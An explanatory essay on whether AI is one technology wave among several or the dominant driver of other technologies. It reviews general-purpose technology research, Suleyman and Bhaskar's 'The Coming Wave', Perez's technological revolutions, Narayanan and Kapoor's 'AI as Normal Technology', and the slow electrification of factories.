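# Is AI one technology wave among several, or the single force that drives the rest?

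## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computing techniques that let machines do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as recognising images, translating, forecasting, and writing text or code. Most people who study its long-run effects expect them to be large, but they disagree about how AI relates to other new technologies. Some see it as one more powerful technology after steam, electricity and the computer, and expect it to arrive alongside others such as biotechnology and robotics. Others think that AI able to do most human thinking would determine how fast all other technologies advance, so the long-run future depends mainly on how AI develops.

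Two people in 2023 could both be convinced that AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones) will transform the century, yet disagree about how the two are related. One sees two technologies advancing together and helping each other, so that if AI research stalled, biology would still advance, though somewhat more slowly. The other thinks most of the progress in biology will happen because of AI, which will predict how molecules behave, propose experiments and eventually run much of the research. Without AI, on this view, biology would continue at its old, slow rate. The two people might expect exactly the same world in 2050 but would probably give different advice about what to fund or regulate first.

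The two positions are roughly those of Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI laboratory DeepMind with Shane Legg in 2010. Suleyman and Bhaskar (2023), in *The Coming Wave*, name AI and synthetic biology as the two core technologies of a single wave. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, Hassabis calls AI potentially the ultimate tool for advancing knowledge. He hopes for a simulated cell on which biologists could experiment perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in the laboratory. Neither man fits his position exactly, because Suleyman also thinks AI contributes to genetic technology, and Hassabis would still check results in the laboratory.

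The first outlook, sometimes called linear, is that technology waves of broadly the same kind follow one another. A technology wave is the spread of a generation of technologies built around one or more new general-purpose technologies. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) describes economic history as six successive waves of innovation, with AI the latest. In this account, electrification transformed industry, digitalisation transformed the exchange of information, and AI is now transforming cognition. A linear pattern doesn't require a constant growth rate. Growth could double from one wave to the next, provided the new wave spread much as its predecessors did and then gave way to another. The pattern would break if a technology changed how all later technologies come about.

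### General-purpose technologies

Both sides use the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, which comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a paper that circulated in 1992 and appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. These features reinforce one another. For example, cheaper electric power gave manufacturers a reason to redesign their machines, and the new machines gave power companies a reason to improve supply. Nuclear power does not qualify because it reached too few industries, however much it changed them.

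In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) used US patents granted between 1990 and 2019 to test whether AI has all three features. To decide which patents counted as AI, they tried four methods: a keyword search, citations to AI research, the World Intellectual Property Organization's classification, and a machine-learning classifier from the US patent office. The keyword search found 67,187 patents and the patent office's classifier found 595,047. All four methods identified the same patent in only 1.36% of the cases where at least one did.

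Hötte and colleagues measured breadth using the later patents that cite AI patents. They worked out the share *s* of those citations coming from each technology field and computed 1 − Σ*s*². The result is 0 if every citation comes from one field and 0.75 if four fields contribute a quarter each. They measured improvement by the growth in patent numbers, and the third feature by how many different technology classes the patent office had assigned to AI patents. All four sets showed all three features to differing degrees, and the small keyword set showed growth and breadth most strongly. In the last years of the data, growth was speeding up in two sets and slowing down in the other two, so a researcher's choice of method could determine whether AI invention appeared to be accelerating or levelling out.

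Patents are an imperfect measure because they count inventions without measuring how much anyone uses them. The patent data also end in 2019, before the systems that made AI familiar to the public. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that those systems turned AI from an application into a general-purpose technology. An older model that predicted pneumonia from one hospital's records might not work at another hospital, whereas a large language model trained on text from across the internet can explain a joke or summarise a contract without specific training in either. This argument strengthens the case that AI has broad uses, but it is based on how the systems work and doesn't show how widely firms use them.

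So AI very likely belongs in the category. That doesn't settle whether it drives other technologies, because steam, electricity and the computer belong there too, and the definition sets no measure of size. Hötte and colleagues also found similar trends in other technologies proposed for the category since 1990, all of which did better on these measures than the average US patent.

### Methods of invention

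A method of invention is a tool that makes research itself more productive, as the microscope did. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) suggest that AI may matter more as a method of invention than as a way to make the existing economy more efficient. They distinguish applications that automate tasks, such as robotics, from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which they think could serve research in almost any field. One of their cases is AtomNet, a drug-discovery program whose maker reports that it far outperforms conventional "docking" software, which estimates how well a candidate drug fits its target. Their broader evidence is a shift since 2009 towards research on applying machine learning. This shift in researchers' effort does not establish that discoveries in other fields came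 any faster.

The distinction matters because it affects how long growth stays higher. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year, all of it thanks to research. A machine that lets every worker produce 10% more, and takes ten years to reach every workplace, adds about one percentage point to annual growth for a decade. Output then stays higher, but growth returns to 2%. A tool that makes researchers 50% more productive could raise growth to 3% for as long as there are discoveries left to make. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes innovations whose effect on productivity growth fades once the market is saturated from two kinds whose effect lasts: general-purpose technologies and inventions in the method of invention. It considers generative AI under both headings.

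Total factor productivity is output per unit of combined labour and capital, so it rises when a country produces more with the same hours of work and the same machines. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from output growth. This is their usual measure of technological progress, although it also includes measurement errors and anything else they left out.

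AI is both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, which makes it harder to choose between the two people of 2023. Biologists can use AI as a general-purpose technology while biotechnology remains a separate field. But because AI is also a method of invention, some of what they go on to discover will be partly due to it. That contribution can be small or large. Geneticists could hardly assemble a genome without computers, yet few people conclude that biotechnology was a by-product of computing. Someone who sees AI as one technology among several can therefore accept its use in research without much difficulty. The view that AI will cause the advances in biology is a stronger claim, because it requires AI to do most of the research or remove the steps that now hold it back.

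### How large a change, and what counts as general AI

People also misunderstand each other because they have different amounts of change in mind. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) distinguishes three degrees of change, which differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. In all three, the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated and well equipped. Electricity is an example, since removing it now would very likely kill huge numbers of people.

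*Narrowly transformative* AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think wider use of existing surveillance tools could be enough. *Transformative* AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and one sign of it would be a general rise in productivity. *Radically transformative* AI would shift the measures of human progress as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI systems that together did most economically relevant tasks might cause such a shift, even if no single system matched a human mind.

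Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find neither clear evidence nor consensus that any single technology has caused radical change by itself. They credit clusters of technologies, perhaps interacting with social conditions, which favours the person who sees several technologies rising together. Yet they also note that the domestication of plants and the steam engine seem to have started the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They add that AI may be less a single technology than a method that yields a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. A cluster that grew from AI would fit both people's descriptions, so relabelling it would not settle which of them is right.

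Those who expect radical change often expect it from general AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do at least as well as they do it. Writers define AGI differently. Suleyman and Bhaskar require it to beat the smartest humans in every cognitive skill. Hassabis requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and suggests testing whether a system given no knowledge from after 1910 can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A forecast date for AGI means little without a definition, because a system could do most office work, and change the economy a good deal, well before it passed Hassabis's test.

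### Three claims that come apart

The case for giving AI a special place usually combines three claims:

1. AI's effect is larger than that of any other technology of its time.
2. Other technologies depend on AI more than AI depends on them.
3. AI speeds up its own improvement.

One can hold any of these without the others. A very cheap new source of energy might raise output more than anything else this century while vaccine research went on much as before, which would be size without dependence. Bacteriologists needed the microscope far more than lens-makers needed bacteriology, but microscopes were never a large part of any economy. How large their effect was depends on how much credit they get for modern medicine, so people who disagree about dependence will often disagree about size as well. Engineers have long used computers to design new chips, so computing has sped up its own improvement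 for decades, without runaway growth in the wider economy.

Dependence between technologies is hard to judge because it tends to run both ways. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could not exist without earlier biology. It learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over thirty to forty years with expensive equipment such as electron microscopes. DeepMind then used it to predict the shapes of all 200 million proteins known to science, which Hassabis says took about a year. Many biologists now rely on AlphaFold.

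Self-improvement varies in strength. AI tools might make AI research 10% faster without speeding it up further, or each gain might produce a larger one until the process reached some limit. People call the second case an intelligence explosion.

There are three views on these claims. The *wave view* is that AI belongs to a cluster of technologies that is the latest in a series of comparable clusters. The *normal-technology view* is named after "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Its holders expect a powerful general-purpose technology to take effect over decades, at the pace institutions adapt. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, contrasts that essay with the views of writers who expect AI that builds better AI to cause unprecedented disruption. Many of those writers hold the *dominant-driver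 view*, that general AI would determine the pace and direction of other technologies and so most of what matters about the long-run future.

| Claim | Wave view | Normal-technology view | Dominant-driver view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect is the largest of its time | Leaves open: AI may lead the cluster or share the lead | Leaves open: AI ranks with electricity and the internet | Accepts |
| Other technologies depend on AI more than the reverse | Rejects: technologies in a cluster speed one another up | Rejects: AI's effects wait on changes elsewhere | Accepts |
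| AI speeds up its own improvement | Can accept, but little rests on it | Accepts at most a mild form | Accepts, usually in a strong form |

Individual writers do not always hold every position in their column. The entries for the wave view are the least certain because its holders have often not addressed each claim separately. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong complains, for instance, that *The Coming Wave* spends a single sentence on its advice to avoid self-improving and autonomous AI. The size of AI's impact distinguishes the views least, because someone could think AI more important than anything since the steam engine and still expect it to follow the same pattern as the steam engine.

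Evidence on five disputes bears on the claims in the table. The first is whether growth over the past few centuries looks like a series of waves, a steady climb or an acceleration. If growth has sped up sharply before, a further jump is easier to believe. The second is whether AI is improving faster, and over a wider range of tasks, than other technologies are. The third is whether other technologies depend on AI. Biomedicine, where the two people of 2023 disagree, is a good place to test this because AI may be driving discovery there or merely advancing beside it. The fourth is about self-improvement, and it depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research and whether the gains feed back into further gains. The fifth is about slow sectors and slow adoption. A bottleneck is a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole. If enough of the economy consists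 of such steps, even very capable AI would change it slowly.

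## The first view: AI as one technology in a sequence of waves

People who hold the wave view disagree about which cluster of technologies AI belongs to. Suleyman and Bhaskar put AI at the centre of a wave that is only now arriving. *What Is AI's Place in History?*, by the economist Carlota Perez (2024), puts it partway through a wave that started with the microprocessor in the 1970s and is still spreading. Others expect medicine to lead the next wave, with AI as one of the technologies that doctors and biologists use.

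### Suleyman and Bhaskar's argument

Suleyman and Bhaskar start from the view that almost every important technology since stone tools has become cheaper and easier to use, and then spread. One of their examples is the car. Carl Benz patented his in 1886 but had sold only 1,709 by 1900. The turning point was Henry Ford's Model T of 1908, and the world now has about 2 billion combustion engines, in everything from lawnmowers to container ships. For lighting, they cite the economist William Nordhaus, who calculated that the labour needed for 54 minutes of good light in the eighteenth century now produces more than fifty years of it. Both examples appear in Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*, a collection of extracts from the book.

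A wave is this process happening to a whole generation of technologies at once. Suleyman and Bhaskar chose AI and synthetic biology as the core of the coming wave because nearly everything people use comes from living things or human intelligence, and engineers are learning to alter both. They also see the two fields' methods as similar, since AI developers work with information stored as ones and zeros and biologists with information stored in DNA.

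They support this with two trends. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022, and the computation used to train the best AI models grew roughly a billionfold in less than ten years. But sequencing only reads DNA, which is much easier than designing an organism, and the amount of computation used to train a model is weak evidence of what the model can do.

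Other technologies, such as robotics and quantum computing, grow around the two core ones, and progress in any of them speeds up the rest. For instance, an AI model might design an enzyme, a robot might make and test hundreds of variants, and the results might help train a better model. Suleyman and Bhaskar call this process "chaotic and cross-catalyzing". But the example they use to introduce the idea runs in only one direction, with AI contributing to a new generation of genetic technologies and robots. If AI helps synthetic biology much more than synthetic biology helps AI, then AI is the more important of the two, even within their own cluster.

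Their main worry is containment, the ability to monitor, limit, control and if necessary shut down a technology. Four features make this wave hard to contain:

- Its technologies are *omni-use*, so general that the same tool serves helpful and harmful ends.
- They *hyper-evolve*, improving very quickly.
- Their effects are *asymmetric*, because a few people can do damage out of all proportion to their numbers.
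- They are increasingly *autonomous*, needing less and less human supervision.

Suleyman illustrates asymmetry with a seminar he attended shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor explained that a DNA synthesiser, a machine that prints strands of DNA, now costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and fits on a bench in a garage. The professor claimed that one person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The story shows why Suleyman is worried, but it is weak evidence for the danger, because he doesn't name the speaker and producing a working pathogen takes much more than owning a synthesiser.

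Suleyman and Bhaskar go too far in regarding the four features as unique to this wave, since electricity was as omni-use as anything since. Autonomy has the weakest precedent among machines, but it isn't unique to AI, because an engineered microbe can also reproduce and spread without supervision. The features therefore give some reason to think this wave will differ from earlier ones, but less reason to single out AI within it.

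### The 24 earlier technologies

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that general-purpose technologies are rare, citing a major study that found only 24 in all of human history. The study is almost certainly *Economic Transformations* (2005), by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. *The Coming Wave* includes it in its select bibliography, and a 2018 article in the *Journal of Futures Studies* gives the same total for their list.

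The dates match as well. According to the extracts in Principus, the book counts seven technologies in the ten thousand years up to 1000 BCE, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the last hundred years. Those are the numbers on the economists' list, provided "the last hundred years" means the twentieth century:

| Period | General-purpose technologies on the 2005 list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1000 BCE | Domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting of ore, wheel, writing, bronze, iron | 7 |
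| Middle Ages to 16th century | Water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing | 3 |
| 18th and 19th centuries | Steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity | 6 |
| 20th century | Motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology | 7 |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology | 1 |

The list already includes biotechnology but not AI. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a later review article by the same three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, explains how biotechnology qualified. Understanding the genetic code was at first only a principle. It became a technology once researchers had enzymes that cut DNA at a chosen point and ways to sort and join the fragments. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used such methods to put frog DNA into a bacterium in 1973, fifty years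 before *The Coming Wave* came out.

Bekar and colleagues' definition of a general-purpose technology casts doubt on the claim that two new ones, AI and synthetic biology, anchor the coming wave. They treat a general-purpose technology as a growing body of knowledge, so the computers of 1945 and 1960 belong to one entry on their list even though the machines were very different. By that rule, synthetic biology is a later stage of biotechnology, and AI could be a later stage of the computer. Suleyman and Bhaskar would then be describing two old technologies that have become much more powerful. They could fairly reply that a late stage can matter more than an early one. But then the count of 24 does little to support their argument, because the biggest changes may come from technologies already on the list.

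A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly summarises the book as a history of 24 technologies with a 25th in progress. The reviewer confuses technologies with waves. One wave can contain several general-purpose technologies, as the agricultural revolution did when people domesticated both plants and animals.

Suleyman and Bhaskar expect each wave to differ from the last. Their counts imply a new general-purpose technology about every 1,400 years up to 1000 BCE, every 33 years between 1700 and 1900, and every 14 years in the past century. They also think technologies build on one another, as the internet built on the computer and the computer on electricity. Waves that arrive faster and faster can still fit the linear outlook.

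The list probably exaggerates the acceleration, because people find it easier to tell recent inventions apart than ancient ones. It has separate entries for the railway, the steamship, the motor vehicle, the aeroplane and the engine that powers the last two, but only one for writing, which developed over thousands of years. Journal of Futures Studies adds that the list is not exhaustive and that some entries are only candidates, because their economic effects had not yet arrived. Determining whether economic growth itself has sped up requires output data rather than a count of inventions.

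A list of this kind can also include one technology on which most of the others depend. Bekar and colleagues imagine that electricity disappears and everyone turns to the next best thing. Semaphore and fast mail could replace the telephone, but nothing could replace computers, the internet or most of the products of biotechnology. They describe biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics as three emerging general-purpose technologies that all need computers and electricity and increasingly affect one another. Biologists cannot work without electricity, but it has never determined what they discover. Other technologies could come to depend on AI in the same way without refuting the wave view.

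### Suleyman's position in 2025

Suleyman now runs Microsoft AI, where in November 2025 he announced a team to build superintelligence, meaning AI that performs far better than humans. His announcement, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), puts AI first much more clearly than the book did. He writes of a "coming wave of superintelligence" and never mentions synthetic biology. He expects such a system to keep improving and to be more valuable than anything people have ever known. Without AI, he writes, the gains of the next decades look much harder to achieve.

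He uses energy as an example of how he thinks other technologies will depend on AI. He predicts cheap, abundant renewable power and storage before 2040, and expects AI to play a big part in delivering it. AI would help researchers develop lighter batteries and new materials, help operators get more out of existing grids, and contribute to the breakthroughs that make fusion power work.

Together, these statements come close to all three claims of the dominant-driver view: that AI has the largest effect, that other technologies depend on it, and that it improves itself. But the absence of synthetic biology from the announcement is weak evidence that Suleyman has changed his mind, because an announcement about an AI team will naturally be about AI. He also still calls AI the next step on a long road of human invention, and he wants systems built for particular fields rather than one unlimited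 system.

His main example of such a system is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's tool for medical diagnosis. By his account, it solved 85% of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case challenges, while human doctors solve about 20% at most. Better diagnosis could help patients a great deal without any new discoveries in biology, so this result shows that AI is useful in medicine but not whether it will drive discovery there.

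### Perez and the five technological revolutions

Perez defines a technological revolution as a cluster of closely related technologies that can transform the whole economy and raise growth for decades. It usually includes a cheap input that nearly every industry uses, such as a fuel or a material, along with new products, new processes and new transport or communication infrastructure. She counts five since the 1770s and thinks that no single technology could have produced any of them.

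| Revolution | Begins | Turning point | Powerful technology that spread partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 1770s | – | – |
| Steam and railways | 1830s | 1840s | Bessemer steel |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1870s | 1890s | Electric power |
| Oil, the automobile and mass production | 1910s | 1930s | Plastics and other synthetics |
| Computing and communications | 1970s | Still under way in 2017 | AI |

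The turning points come from *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (Perez, 2017), which divides each revolution into two periods. During *installation*, investors fund extensive experimentation, new industries destroy old ones, and a financial bubble grows and bursts. Established firms are slow to respond because their habits have served them well. Canal engineers dismissed the railways, and railway magnates later thought the car impractical.

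The turning point follows the crash. It is a time of inequality, unemployment and political unrest, when governments can create new institutions. If they do this well, *deployment* begins and the technologies spread through the whole economy, as they did in the Victorian boom, the Belle Époque around 1900 and the decades after the Second World War. Perez does not think a golden age is guaranteed. In the 1930s fascist, communist and democratic governments all used mass production, with very different results.

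She places AI in the fifth revolution mainly because it depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors. All three help to mechanise mental work. The microprocessor and the internet were the first two stages of the revolution, and AI may be the third, along with robotics and the connection of everyday objects to the internet.

Perez compares AI to the plastics of the 1930s. Polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber had almost unlimited uses. They soon spread from textiles to construction, made many skills obsolete, and destroyed the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. Yet she regards them as a revolutionary technology within the age of mass production, which was already under way, and not as a technological revolution in their own right.

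AI might also prepare the way for a sixth technological revolution. Steel spread during the second revolution before becoming central to the third, and the computers of the 1950s and 1960s came before the microprocessor, which made computing central to the fifth. Perez imagines the sixth as a combination of AI, biotechnology and new materials, or as a revolution centred on biotechnology and nanotechnology. She doubts that AI has already started such a revolution, but leaves open the possibility that it will.

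AI's dependence on earlier technology does not by itself rule it out as a separate revolution. Microprocessors need electricity, and Perez still counts computing as a revolution in its own right. By her definition, AI would qualify if it brought with it a new cluster that includes a cheap input and an infrastructure. Someone who disagrees with her could argue that it does, with machine reasoning as the input and data centres as the infrastructure.

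Perez's treatment of electricity also shows that her classification reveals little about how important a technology is. She treats electrical engineering as part of the steel age because generators and long-distance cables required cheap steel. Yet Bekar and colleagues rank electricity among the most pervasive general-purpose technologies. A reader could accept Perez's whole scheme and still compare AI to electricity in the 1890s, which would make AI far more important than the comparison with plastics suggests.

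The timing is harder to defend. In the three revolutions before computing, the turning point came roughly ten to twenty years after the start. In 2017, more than forty years after the microprocessor, Perez thought computing was still in its turning point. By 2024 she thought it was on the threshold of a golden age. She acknowledges that this revolution has lasted much longer than the others, and thinks politics and a financial system detached from the real economy are holding it back. She may be right, but if the turning point can come after twenty years or after fifty, the pattern is little help in predicting when AI will have its main effects.

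In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argue that digital technology is starting a new era. In response, Perez agrees that the first four revolutions replaced muscle power and that computing replaces brain power, and she concedes that computing might therefore be the first of a second set. But she thinks it is too early to tell, because biotechnology or nanotechnology might next alter something else that people have always taken as fixed.

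She attributes the recurring pattern to the predictable way people and societies behave under capitalism, not to the technologies themselves. If managers' habits and investors' enthusiasms produce the two periods, AI that merely helps managers and investors should leave the pattern in place. General AI might break it by running firms and allocating capital itself, because that would change the behaviour on which her forecast relies.

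### Waves led by medicine or by strong AI

Perez belongs to a tradition that goes back to Nikolai Kondratiev, a Soviet economist who in the 1920s described cycles of about fifty years in prices and output. Economists still dispute whether the statistics show such cycles. Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Andrey Korotayev use the cycles to forecast the next wave in *Forthcoming Kondratieff Wave, Cybernetic Revolution, and Global Ageing* (2017). They expect that wave to merge, in the 2030s and 2040s, with the last phase of a "cybernetic revolution" that began in the 1950s. Its characteristic products would be self-regulating systems.

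They expect the breakthrough to come in medicine, largely because ageing populations will need it. Medicine would then draw biotechnology, nanotechnology, robotics, computing and cognitive technologies into a single complex. But medicine is a field that uses technologies, and AI can be one of them. The forecast is therefore compatible with AI producing most of the discoveries in the next wave, even if the demand comes from patients. It conflicts with the stronger idea that AI will set the direction of progress, which it attributes to the needs of an ageing population.

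The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes much closer to the dominant-driver view. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Genetics would let people reprogram their biology, and nanotechnology would let them rebuild bodies and objects molecule by molecule. By robotics he mainly means strong AI, machines with at least human intelligence. He considers this the most powerful of the three because greater intelligence can improve everything else, including itself.

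### Are the lists any use for forecasting?

The economic historian Alexander Field has questioned whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a category. Bekar and colleagues report his examples of the cotton gin, which had a single purpose but arguably a large effect on productivity, and the felt-tipped pen, a general-purpose innovation that made little difference.

In reply, they set six tests for a general-purpose technology:

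1. It develops together with a group of supporting technologies.
2. It makes many further inventions possible.
3. Some of those inventions change society, politics or the economy.
4. It has no close substitute.
5. People use it across much of the economy.
6. It starts out crude and improves.

The felt-tipped pen fails the test because writers have plenty of other pens. The three-masted sailing ship passes, although it had only one broad use, because the trade it carried encouraged joint-stock companies and marine insurance. The authors admit that there will always be borderline cases, but point out that economists usefully sort industries into monopolies, oligopolies and competitive markets even though the number of firms varies almost continuously.

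This is a reasonable defence of the category, but it doesn't make the category useful for forecasting. Bekar and colleagues say that the laser passes their tests too. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, yet lasers caused no great economic disruption because they fitted easily into existing ways of working. If the category includes both the laser and electricity, knowing that AI belongs to it tells us very little about how large AI's effect will be.

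Another difficulty is that people set a wave's boundaries after the event. Bekar and colleagues concede that starting and ending dates must be "somewhat arbitrary". They mention a study that dates the electrical era from 1894 to 1930, although many inventions since 1930 would have been impossible without electricity. Perez places AI in a fifth wave, Zeytoon-Nejad makes it the sixth, and Grinin and his co-authors assign the sixth to medicine. They are all looking at much the same history, so we cannot choose between them on that basis alone.

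Perez defends her dates by pointing to what people can learn from them. If a second machine age is just beginning, the only comparable period is England in the first decades of the industrial revolution, but if the present is a turning point, governments can also study the 1840s, the 1890s and the 1930s. That is a good reason to hope her dates are right, but it isn't evidence for them.

Naming the next general-purpose technology is riskier still. Bekar and colleagues say that the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology was clear early on, while the computer and the internet surprised people. They add that hydrogen fuel cells had much of the necessary potential but never became efficient enough to spread. Nanotechnology, which is on the 2005 list, has so far disappointed. Peter McCluskey, in a *Book review* of *The Coming Wave* posted on LessWrong, recalls that Eric Drexler predicted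 great things for it in 1986. Fifteen years later, a few venture capitalists were discussing investments of a few million dollars, and much of the public money went to chemistry and physics projects that had adopted the name "nanotech".

McCluskey contrasts this with 2022, when investors put billions into AI companies, some of them only months old. This investment shows that people with money at stake expect results from AI, which was not true of nanotechnology. It does not show that AI will reorganise the economy, since railway investors also lost fortunes in a bubble. The comparison suggests some caution about synthetic biology, which Suleyman and Bhaskar place beside AI largely because of what it may do later.

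Reviewers disagree about whether the book goes too far or not far enough. The reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly thinks it overstates the threat from AI and synthetic biology. An economist reviewing it for the Society of Professional Economists does not share Suleyman and Bhaskar's view that technology overcomes everything in its way. McCluskey expects larger changes than most readers will, and complains that Suleyman is vague about what failure would look like and that his advice is too ordinary for challenges of this size.

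McCluskey also suggests taking the forecasts with clear dates more seriously than the others, which seems a fair way to judge the book. One such forecast is that an AI system given $100,000 will turn it into $1 million on Amazon in a few months. Suleyman expected this to happen within a year with minor human help and within three to five years with none, which anyone can check. He also wrote in 2023 that AI looked set to reach human-level performance "across a very wide range of tasks" within three years, but that is harder to check because people can disagree about which tasks count.

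Suleyman and Bhaskar expect to be accused of exaggerating, and they attribute much of that criticism to "pessimism aversion", an instinctive refusal to accept that something seriously destabilising might happen. Suleyman first noticed it when he warned a group of technology founders and executives about job losses and cyberweapons and was met with blank stares. Pessimism aversion may well explain an audience's silence, but people could feel it just as strongly about a forecast that turned out to be wrong. The executives also reasonably asked why economic indicators showed no sign of the changes he was describing, and pessimism aversion doesn't answer that question.

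## The second view: AI as normal technology that spreads slowly

Electricity eventually transformed the economy, but its effects barely showed up in the statistics for decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to follow a similar path. Such a delay would answer the executives who asked Suleyman why economic indicators showed no sign of the changes he predicted.

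Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI will bring change slowly and that people can keep control of it, as they have of other powerful technologies. They are not predicting small effects, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they admit that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They chose "normal" to signal that they oppose treating AI as an exception to everything known about technology.

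The label "normal technology" still misleads some readers. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan seems to expect AI to develop gradually, over a few decades, into something very like AGI. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and the post raises the question of what they will move to when machines take over mental work as well. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of the remaining work will be controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

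"AI as Normal Technology" argues mainly that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, and that many steps lie between a more capable model and a changed society. The paper rightly calls this a very weak claim, almost a tautology, but the claim doesn't establish how long those steps take. To conclude that they will take decades, the paper also needs to show that the later steps are slow and that better AI would not speed them up much.

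### Four stages and their speed limits

The original essay separates AI methods, applications and adoption, which move on different timescales (summarized in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor now divide adoption into two stages, because an individual can learn a new tool much faster than a profession can change its rules. The examples below come from Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, which are based on the essay.

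| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and some knowledge requires slow experiments |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Developers must make a capable model reliable in real conditions |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People take time to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, professions and laws have to change together |

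Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the limit on applications with two systems that learn from their own experience. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, played against itself for a few hours and became better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and the driving supplies better data. But that loop took more than twenty years, because a car that is still learning can kill someone. They expect the same limit wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy.

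To study adoption, they looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways their developers did not foresee. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

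Adaptation can be slower still. Air traffic control runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems caused by not modernising are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technologies have already made quick, while regulation or another outside constraint holds up the rest.

### How electricity reached the factory floor

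The best-known precedent is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David used in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) to try to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. In 1899, twenty years after the invention of the electric light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. David wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

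Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because they were laid out around steam or water power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory.

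Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The motors let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but they did not change how work moved through the building.

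The next step was *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a few related machines. *Unit drive* followed, with a separate motor for every machine. This let owners remove the overhead shafts, so they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of production, and alter one department without shutting down the others.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Manufacturing output per hour (1879 = 100) |
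|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 322 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Total factor productivity growth in manufacturing increased even more sharply, from less than 1% a year for about three decades to more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929 (David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*). Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. The surge began nearly forty years after Edison's first sales.

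David and Wright attribute much of the delay to steam-powered factories that still worked well enough, which owners had little reason to demolish. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914, as regional utilities built large power stations and longer transmission lines. The investment boom of the 1920s then let firms build new plants around unit drive. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* finds the same obstacle in North Carolina, where money already invested in older equipment kept established manufacturers from taking full advantage of electricity.

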